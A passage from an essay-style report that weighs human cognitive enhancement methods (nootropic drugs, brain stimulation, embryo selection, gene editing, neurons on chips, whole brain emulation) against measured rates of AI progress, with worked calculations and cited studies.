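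Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention most, by just over 0.4 standard deviations each. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a much larger figure, 1.4, from an earlier meta-analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that this earlier analysis found a benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. *The impact of neuroscience on society* adds that the benefit to learning appears mainly when researchers test people after a delay, so the drugs may help the brain store what it has learned.

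On harder tasks, being more alert does not always mean thinking better. In a 2017 trial, 39 chess players took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and played more than 3,000 short games against a computer. On the drugs, they thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time, and their overall results did not improve significantly. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, the players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Volunteers on stimulants worked longer and tried more combinations, but the items they packed were worth less in total.

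*Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* reports that no studies had followed healthy users over long periods, so the drugs' long-term safety is also uncertain. Benson-Tilsen dismisses this class of methods as "weaksauce." He is more interested in finding signaling molecules that would switch on large genetic programs in the adult brain, such as those behind children's capacity to learn. He concedes that he has not studied the idea closely and that the adult brain may have permanently lost some of the necessary connections.

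### Stimulation and schooling

Electrical stimulation sends a current of one or two milliamperes through electrodes on the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues ran 59 analyses of how a single session of steady current affects thinking in healthy people, and found no significant effect in any of them. Alternating current may work better. Shrey Grover and colleagues combined 102 studies of it in 2023 and found modest to moderate improvements in memory, attention and reasoning, although the studies included patients as well as healthy people.

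Magnetic stimulation uses a coil beside the head to induce currents in the brain. André Brunoni and Marie-Anne Vanderhasselt found in 2014 that repeated pulses made people slightly faster and more accurate on a working-memory task. A small gain on one laboratory task shortly after treatment is weak evidence that stimulation would make someone better at research.

Schooling has the best-supported effect of all. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Some of the evidence comes from reforms that forced children to stay in school longer, so those gains can't be explained by cleverer pupils choosing to stay on. But schooling may improve particular skills more than general ability, and the people most likely to work on advanced AI have already had 20 years of schooling.

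### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Genetic selection could raise cognitive ability by more than any current drug. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs and usually transfers one embryo at a time to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

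The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = M(n) × S,

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws, measured in standard deviations, and S is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among siblings. M is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, in the whole population. Siblings share much of their DNA, and the genetic variance among them is half that of the population. This reduces S to 4.7/√2, or 3.35 points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is

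1.54 × 3.35 = 5.2 IQ points.

The same calculation gives the gains for other scores and numbers of embryos, in IQ points:

| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Most of the disagreement among published estimates is about which row of the table applies. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected gains of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 18.8 from the best of a hundred, figures that correspond to a score explaining half of the variance. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the technology of the time would yield only about 2.5 points, close to the smallest figure in the table. They also tested the method on height in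 28 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them.

Scores often predict less well within families than between them. Parents who pass on variants associated with success at school may also provide more books and safer neighborhoods, and studies of unrelated people mix the two effects. Siblings share a home, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the variants. In an article from UC Davis, Emily Merchant reports that the latest score for years of education explained about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If an IQ score lost predictive power in the same proportion, the gain of 5.2 points would shrink to 3.0.

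IVF reduces the gain further, because many transferred embryos do not lead to a birth. If each transfer has a 50% chance of success and the parents try the next-ranked embryo after each failure, the average gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 3.8. Ten embryos is also an optimistic number, and Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that this makes selection a poor fit for infertile couples, the main users of IVF.

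The outcome for any one child is also very uncertain. Siblings' IQs typically vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. With a gain of 5.2 points, the chosen child would score higher than a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time.

### What companies claim

Several American companies now sell such predictions. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight entered the market with a predictor that it said could add six to nine IQ points. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics published a new model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the model explained about 19% of the variation in intelligence in a test on siblings. Nucleus expects a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos, which means an expected gain of 7.2 points over an average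 embryo. This agrees with the table, so the company's calculation is sound if the 19% figure is correct.

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, has argued that no score of this kind could do so well. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev took 14% as the most of the variation among siblings that common variants could explain, and calculated that choosing among ten embryos would gain at most about six points. The best public score at the time explained 4.9%, which would give 3.6 points.

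Much of the gap between Gusev and the companies comes from how they treat errors in the IQ tests. Herasight checked its genetic score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a 13-question test. The score explained about 13% of the variance in their results, which is within Gusev's limit. But when people take such a short test twice, their results correlate at only 0.61. After correcting for this, the company estimated that its score explains about 21% of the variance in underlying ability. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about ability than about one short test, but it assumes that the test's errors are random. Herasight has also kept secret how it builds the score, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

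Gusev points out that one person's IQ score differs by an average of eight points between two tests taken a month apart, which is more than the gain from selection. Parents may therefore not see a difference in their own child. Over many children, however, random test errors cancel out, while a true increase of six points would remain.

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening, as Porneso reports. In September 2026, an advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye color and disease risk. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The watchdog objected that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have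 the highest IQ as an adult. Embryo selection could still raise IQ on average without reliably identifying that embryo.

Even a gain of seven points per child would barely raise a country's average IQ. About 2.6% of American babies are born through IVF. If all of their parents selected embryos for IQ and each child gained seven points, the average for their generation would rise by less than 0.2 points.

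### What the scores leave out

Most of the data behind these scores comes from people of European descent. In American children, the effect of Herasight's score was 66% as large for African Americans as for European Americans and 59% as large for East Asian Americans. A variant that only lies near a causal one can be a good marker for it in one population and a poor marker in another.

Scores also depend on the environment of the people studied. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score for educational achievement based on women in the 16th century, which would predict nothing now because hardly any of them could go to school. A company selecting embryos today has to assume that the same variants will matter when the children grow up, by which time AI may do much of the work that schooling prepared people for.

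Most variants affect several traits, so selecting for one trait changes others. Earlier research linked some variants associated with higher cognitive ability to autism and anorexia. Herasight tested its score against 20 psychological traits and found mostly favorable associations, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit and no significant increase in autistic traits. The children studied had ordinary scores, so these associations may not hold for a child whose score is far outside the usual range.

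Gusev also describes a more puzzling analysis of British data, in which variants that raised IQ in people who carried them tended to go with lower IQ in people who did not inherit them from parents who carried them (a correlation of −0.59). Bias in who volunteers for studies could explain part of this but apparently not all. He takes the result as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what the scores measure, and does not conclude that the genes really have opposite effects in parents and children.

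### Repeated selection

Choosing once from ten embryos uses only the variation between two parents. Repeating the choice over several generations in a laboratory would be much more powerful. Technicians would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from equally good embryos, and choose again. Each round might take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130, if the genetic score used to choose embryos explained 50% of the variance in IQ. If it explained only 10%, five rounds would add at most 26 points.

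Benson-Tilsen favors a variant that works on chromosomes. When the body makes an egg or sperm, it shuffles the two copies of each chromosome and keeps one of each. If cells could do this in a dish, technicians could keep the best-scoring cells, fuse them and repeat. He estimates that this could raise the score by 10 standard deviations for around $100,000 and a few months' work. IQ would rise less, because the score predicts it imperfectly. If the score explains at least a ninth of the variance in IQ, each standard deviation of score corresponds to at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ, so the gain would be at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. If it explains only 4.9%, Gusev's figure for siblings, the gain would be about 33 points.

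Both figures fall well short of Benson-Tilsen's goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. He estimates that one person in a trillion reaches that level. He thinks the philosophical problems of making advanced AI safe may be too hard for anyone less able.

The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Egg and sperm DNA carries chemical marks that determine which genes will be active in the embryo, and an embryo with the wrong marks does not develop properly. According to Benson-Tilsen, the main bottleneck is setting these marks correctly. In 2023, Japanese researchers made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only 7 of 630 embryos became pups. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells by a different method. About 9% of the eggs developed for six days after fertilization,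 and all had abnormal chromosomes. British law allows fertility treatment only with eggs and sperm produced in a person's body. The United States has no law specifically about lab-made eggs and sperm, but a clinic would need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to use them.

Nobody knows whether adding up small effects still works so far beyond the existing range. Evidence from farm animals suggests that it can. When researchers raised different strains of chicken on the same feed, a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms at eight weeks, compared with 0.9 kilograms for a 1957 strain. Breeders had moved the whole population far outside its original range, but the heavy birds are prone to leg and heart problems. Parents would need to avoid such mistakes in their own child, without the breeders' option of correcting them in the next generation.

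### Editing embryos

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, uses a short guide molecule to find a chosen DNA sequence and an enzyme to cut it. Newer versions change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases.

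Intelligence would need many more edits, because each variant has such a small effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. Each edit would also have to change the variant that causes the difference. Selection can use a marker near that variant, because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA intact, but editing the marker alone does nothing. Porneso notes that almost all the relevant variants lie in DNA with no known function, which makes the causal ones hard to identify.

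The risk of error also grows with the number of edits. If each of 100 edits has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, only 37% of embryos will escape it. Early safety results were poor. In 2020, Michael Zuccaro and colleagues cut one gene in human embryos with CRISPR and found that about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and some cells then lost large parts of the chromosome. An embryo can also end up with edits in only some of its cells, so a test of a few cells may miss a fault elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen proposes avoiding this by editing stem cells and keeping only those without errors, but turning them into an embryo requires the same chemical marks that are an obstacle to repeated selection.

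The first known gene-edited babies were born in China in 2018, after the scientist He Jiankui tried to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country expressly allowed it. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of such pregnancies. Some advocates still hope to combine editing with embryo screening, lab-grown eggs and artificial wombs. According to the American public radio station WYSU (2026), futurists call this combination the "Gattaca Stack", after a film about a society ruled by genetic selection.

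### Editing adults

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is forming, so changing them later would achieve little. If a set of edits would add 45 points in an embryo, but only half of that effect remained available in adulthood and the editor reached 30% of neurons, the gain would be about seven points, assuming the effects scaled down proportionally.

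Researchers still lack a good way to deliver gene editors to the brain. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep out most large molecules, and the modified viruses that usually carry gene therapies provoke an immune response that makes repeat doses difficult. In 2025, a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening disorder by correcting a single letter of DNA in the liver. The liver readily takes up the fatty particles that carried the editor, and the baby needed only one correction in a fraction of the liver's cells. Making hundreds of edits in billions of neurons would be far harder, and because neurons rarely divide, the brain could not easily replace those that the editor damaged.

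The law is more permissive about gene editing in adults because they can consent and do not pass the changes on to their children. Regulators already allow trials of editing for serious illnesses, but they would be much slower to approve one for healthy volunteers, who have more to lose. Some readers of Benson-Tilsen's overview replied that an advanced AI might solve these biological problems sooner than people could. That would help raise human intelligence, but too late for his purpose, which is to have more capable people in charge before such an AI exists.

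### Ethical objections

In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, Ball (2026) objects to letting parents choose the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Defenders reply that in the eugenics programs of the 20th century, states had people sterilized and killed, while these parents choose freely among their own embryos. But social pressure can limit that freedom. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel argues that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life.

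A child cannot consent to selection or editing. Nobody consents to their genes, but an experimental edit exposes a child to risks that ordinary conception does not. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the lack of consent is a real drawback, but replies that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity.

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) warns that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding could spread the benefit more evenly, as it does for schooling, but only if voters wanted it. They may be more willing than they admit. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey in which people asked in general terms favored screening for disease over screening for intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low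 IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

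## Grown neural tissue and emulated brains

Drugs, stimulation and genetic changes can improve a brain only within the limits of space, energy and signal speed in a living head. Two other approaches try to use the brain's methods outside the head. One grows living neurons on chips as computing hardware. The other, whole brain emulation, copies a particular brain into a computer model that behaves as the brain does.

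### Neurons on a chip

Researchers usually make stem cells from a donor's skin cells, then turn them into neurons with chemicals or added genes. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues spread about a million cells over a chip with 26,400 electrodes in eight square millimeters. An incubator kept the cells at 36°C, and the team replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days. Mouse neurons were ready after about 10 days, while some human neurons took 80.

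The chip could record spikes at 1,024 electrodes, but only eight could deliver separately controlled pulses. At 40 pulses a second, choosing which of the eight electrodes to pulse conveys at most 120 bits per second, less than half of what one cone in the eye can transmit.

Training a culture is also hard, because nobody can adjust its synapses one by one as software adjusts an AI model's weights. Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory that brains act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, random pulses after a mistake should teach a culture to avoid that mistake.

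### The Pong experiment

They tested this with a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to return a ball. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. Every 10 milliseconds, software compared the spikes in two parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the same brief burst. After a miss, they gave random pulses for four seconds.

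The main measure was the average number of hits before a miss. Both mouse and human cultures did better in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five. In those last 15 minutes they also outperformed chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by computer-generated noise. In a further experiment, cultures improved when misses were followed by random pulses, but not when misses were followed by silence or when the game continued without feedback.

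This is reasonable evidence that feedback changed the cultures' behavior, but the learning was slight, and the cultures seemed to start from scratch in each session. They did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half. The human cultures began worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was making up that difference. The team did not randomize the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected to the claims of sentience and intelligence. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not require feeling.

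*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared the cultures with AI programs that learn by trial and error. The cultures did better when both had the same small amount of play. But a program can play thousands of simulated games in the time a culture plays one, so this advantage matters only where experience is scarce.

### Living computers for sale

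Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the Pong experiment, now sells a self-contained version called the CL1 for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). A rack of 20 units began running in Singapore in August 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that another 120 are running in Melbourne and that the neurons live for six months. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in November the company linked 15 units into a system called HIVE.

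In February 2026 the company showed a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. The character wandered around, fired its weapons clumsily and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. It is unclear how much of the playing the neurons did, because ordinary software translated their spikes into moves and was itself learning. The software's developer, Sean Cole, warned that it "tends to start becoming a policy head," meaning it may learn to play without help from the neurons. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, notes that Cole included settings that let others test whether the neurons contribute anything.

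Cortical Labs says its systems need minimal energy. Each CL1 draws about 25 watts, according to a company figure reported in *A data centre rack running on living neurons* (Stan, 2026). With 200,000 neurons per unit, that is 125 microwatts per neuron, roughly 600,000 times the 0.0002 microwatts that a neuron in the brain uses. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) gives a count equivalent to 800,000 neurons per unit, which would reduce the ratio to about 160,000.

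Almost all of the CL1's 25 watts goes to life support and electronics, since 200,000 neurons in a brain would use only 40 microwatts. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 200,000 neurons do the equivalent of 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, which takes a Rubin accelerator about a milliwatt. That is roughly 25 times the power the cells would use in a brain, but only 1/25,000 of what the whole CL1 draws. Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark supporting the claim of low energy use.

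### Why the tissue stays small

A larger culture could spread the cost of life support over more neurons, but thick tissue runs short of oxygen. Oxygen can reach the center of a ball of tissue by diffusion only if the radius R satisfies

R ≤ √(6DC/M).

D measures how quickly oxygen diffuses, about 2 × 10^-9 square meters per second in tissue. C is the oxygen concentration at the surface, about 0.2 moles per cubic meter in fluid exposed to air. M is the rate at which the tissue uses oxygen per unit volume. For a 1.2-liter brain that uses 20 watts and gets 450 kilojoules from each mole of oxygen, M is 0.037 moles per cubic meter per second. The maximum radius is then a quarter of a millimeter, and the core of any larger ball of equally active tissue dies.

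The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to organoids of about this size, which are small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In a 2024 paper, the company described organoids that were half a millimeter across, had about 10,000 cells and eight electrodes each, and lived for up to 100 days. The company can reward them with dopamine, a chemical messenger, by using light to release it into the fluid.

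Brains avoid the oxygen limit with a dense network of capillaries, which nobody can yet build into a large organoid. In 2022, Omer Revah and colleagues transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, whose blood vessels grew into the tissue. That keeps the tissue alive but confines it to the space inside a skull.

Cultured neurons also lack the main advantages of machines. They are as slow as neurons in a brain, and when a culture dies, nobody can transfer what it learned to a new one. They may be more useful for testing drugs than for competing with AI chips.

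### How to emulate a brain

An emulation keeps the brain's organization and replaces its cells with software. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary could copy their style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain that cause behavior, so it could recall the event or report that the memory was gone.

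The work has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals fix the tissue in place, which kills it.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometers thick, and electron microscopes image each one. Tracing synapses takes a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometers.
3. Trace the connections. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Infer how each neuron and synapse behaves, including its strength, its timing and how it changes with experience.
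5. Run the model, with a real or simulated body to supply its senses and carry out its actions.

Tracing has to be extremely accurate. A one-millimeter axon crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometers thick. If the software makes one mistake per 50,000 slices on average, it will follow only 37% of such axons correctly from end to end.

### From worm to human

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and describe the field in late 2025.

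| Brain | Neurons | Map of connections | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Single circuits and behaviors |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
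| Human | About 10^11 | One cubic millimeter, under 0.0001% | Full-size networks with estimated connections |

The first map of a worm's nervous system took 15 years and was published in 1986. Correcting the map of the fly's 50 million synapses took 33 person-years. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that mouse while it was alive. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the sample's axons. Teams are now working on volumes of 10 cubic millimeters.

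The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish larva. At $100 each, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The best electron microscopes image about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second and cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. Those figures give the following totals at a resolution of 10 nanometers:

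| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | 5 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Scanning time for one microscope | 80 years | 190,000 years |
| Scanning cost | $0.7 to 3.5 billion | $1.7 to 8.3 trillion |
| Uncompressed data | 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) | 2,400 exabytes |
| Corrections at 3.5 hours per neuron | 120,000 person-years | 175 million person-years |

Experts needed 3.5 hours for each neuron in the human sample. A large science program could map a mouse brain if software made most of the corrections, but mapping a human brain would require methods about a thousand times cheaper. The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 over about four decades, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about another 50 years.

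Progress could be faster than that. New AI methods have cut the most important tracing errors at least tenfold. Expansion microscopy embeds tissue in a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the tissue's synapses. In 2025, a team using this method traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as with electron microscopes. Its microscope was about a tenth as fast but far cheaper.

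### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B. If each signal adds 1 to the neuron's voltage and the neuron fires at 1.5, it fires only when A and B are both active. If it fires at 0.5, either one is enough. If it fires at 0.5 but B's signal subtracts 1, it fires only when A is active and B is not. A map that shows only which cells are connected would be the same in all three cases.

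Electron microscopes show a synapse's size and shape but reveal little about its molecules, which determine its strength and timing. The images also tend to miss gap junctions, electrical connections about two nanometers wide. When researchers activated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others, signals often traveled differently than expected from the worm's wiring map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that bypass the wiring and act at a distance. This is one reason nobody has fully emulated the worm, almost 40 years after its wiring was first mapped.

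A fly brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues shows how much a map can still explain. They gave every neuron the same simple behavior, predicted from the images whether each one excites or inhibits others, and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of synapses. The team could check 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91% were correct. But the model's neurons were silent until stimulated, and it left out gap junctions and most chemical signaling. Predicting which neurons trigger feeding is also much easier than reproducing one fly's habits and memories.

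Recordings of living brains can help fill in the missing values, but many combinations of values can produce the same activity. Researchers can rule some of these out by switching individual neurons on and off, but they cannot do this throughout a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that recording all of a human brain's neurons at once will remain impossible. They propose learning in small animals how a synapse's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. Expansion microscopy would help because it can label molecules as well as show connections. But if the rules were slightly wrong for people, researchers would have no complete recording of the original brain to reveal the error.

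### What an emulation would gain

Emulation is the only form of enhancement that could improve as far as computers can. An emulated engineer running a thousand times faster than a person could do ten years of work in less than four days. Her employer could copy her as easily as any other software, and better chips would make her cheaper to run. Emulations could therefore raise total human output as well as individual ability, and fast ones could oversee AI systems that decide too quickly for ordinary people to check.

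The hardware for emulating a human brain would be expensive at first. In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues described a network of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on about 14,000 GPUs, at best 65 times slower than real time. Its wiring was a statistical estimate from brain scans, so it tested the computers but did not emulate any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a mouse emulation would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons need the same, emulating a person would take 1.5 to 3 petabytes. That would fill the memory of 5,000 to 10,000 Rubin chips, which would use 13 to 26 megawatts. The largest AI data center of November 2026 could then run only 40 to 80 such emulations.

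An AI system does not have to simulate cells, so it can do more with the same chips. Emulations would benefit from faster hardware as much as AI does, but they would start far behind and inherit human weaknesses, such as attending to one train of thought at a time. Engineers could try to remove those weaknesses, but each change would make the emulation less like the person it came from.

The scan also destroys the original brain. Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person or would be conscious at all. The emulation could preserve the volunteer's skills and values even if the volunteer did not survive in any sense they cared about.

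### Which would come first

The technology needed for emulation may arrive only with advanced AI. Correcting a map by hand would take 175 million years of labor, so software would have to do nearly all of it. Software would probably also have to infer the behavior of up to 10^15 synapses from their appearance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. An AI that could do the work of many thousands of neuroscientists might complete the project quickly, but by then people would already have fallen behind it.

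As with implants, partial success could help AI first. An emulation is useful only if nearly everything in it is right, but a single discovery about how the cortex learns could help AI developers. Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might lead first to AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone's values. This danger remains speculative, because maps of connections have contributed little to leading AI systems so far. Researchers already rely on AI to trace neurons, so emulations could come first only if AI became good at mapping brains well before it matched human abilities, or if governments held back more general systems in the meantime.

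## Comparing the rates of improvement

AI developers measure progress in months, while most ways of enhancing people take years or decades. Whether people could keep pace depends on how large that difference is and how long AI can keep improving at its current rate.

### Three measures of AI growth

The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance than it did a year earlier. Together, these increase training computing about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

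The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than this if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips for each training run. But if they relied only on a larger share, that share would have to double every year. A run that used 1% of the supply today would need all of it in under seven years, so training compute cannot outgrow chip production for long.

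METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability more directly. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. In January 2026, one of the measure's creators still stood by a forecast that models would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. At the newer rate, they would reach 167 hours in less than ten months.

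### Why none of them measures intelligence

Training compute and chip sales measure what goes into AI, and the results do not rise in proportion. Since late 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year, so each fivefold increase in training compute has come with roughly the same gain. Compute can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

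Nobody can say whether 14 points is a large or a small gain in intelligence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer, so one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or a great one.

Time horizons have this problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

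The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. One 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Individual estimates are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

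A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but errors in that conversion are unlikely to explain the whole gap. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

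### The pace of human enhancement

Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, and in November 2026 it announced approval for a pivotal trial. The implant had 1,024 channels on both dates. Training compute growing fivefold a year would have increased about 90-fold in that time.

The measures that do improve steadily can go on the same scale as those for AI.

| What improves | Time to double or halve | Orders of magnitude per year |
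|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | 3.6 months | 1.0 |
| Compute used to train leading models | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 9 months | 0.4 |
| Neurons that researchers can record at once | 3.6 to 7.4 years | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Cost of mapping each neuron in a brain | about 5 years | 0.06 |

Drugs and embryo selection do not belong in the table because their gains do not build up. A stimulant works within hours, but its effect does not keep growing over years of use. Embryo selection provides one gain per generation. A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and, after scientific training, start independent research around 2055.

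### When AI hardware would reach its ceiling

Forethought's estimates leave 6.5 orders of magnitude for more efficient chips and 5 for power on Earth, or 11.5 in total. Dividing by the annual growth rate gives the time until AI hardware reaches that ceiling:

11.5 / 0.7 = 16 years, and 11.5 / 0.4 = 29 years.

If the growth continued, AI hardware would reach its ceiling between about 2043 and 2055. The first children selected today would then be between 15 and 28 years old. The hardware would reach its ceiling sooner under the lower estimates of room for growth given earlier.

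| Ceiling | Orders of magnitude left | Years at 0.7 a year | Years at 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 11.5 | 16 | 29 |
| Corrected estimate with ordinary logic | 9 | 13 | 23 |
| Corrected estimate with present chip technology | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The slower rate is the better guide, because a training run cannot use more chips than exist. However, the calculation based on it assumes that chip efficiency and power supply reach their limits together. Chips become 29 to 40% more efficient each year, or 0.11 to 0.15 orders of magnitude. The rest of the growth in computing power, 0.25 to 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, comes from using more electricity. At those rates, power use would grow by the available 5 orders of magnitude in 17 to 20 years, while chips would take 45 to 59 years to reach their efficiency limit. Fast growth would then end in the mid-2040s, followed by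 decades of slower improvement.

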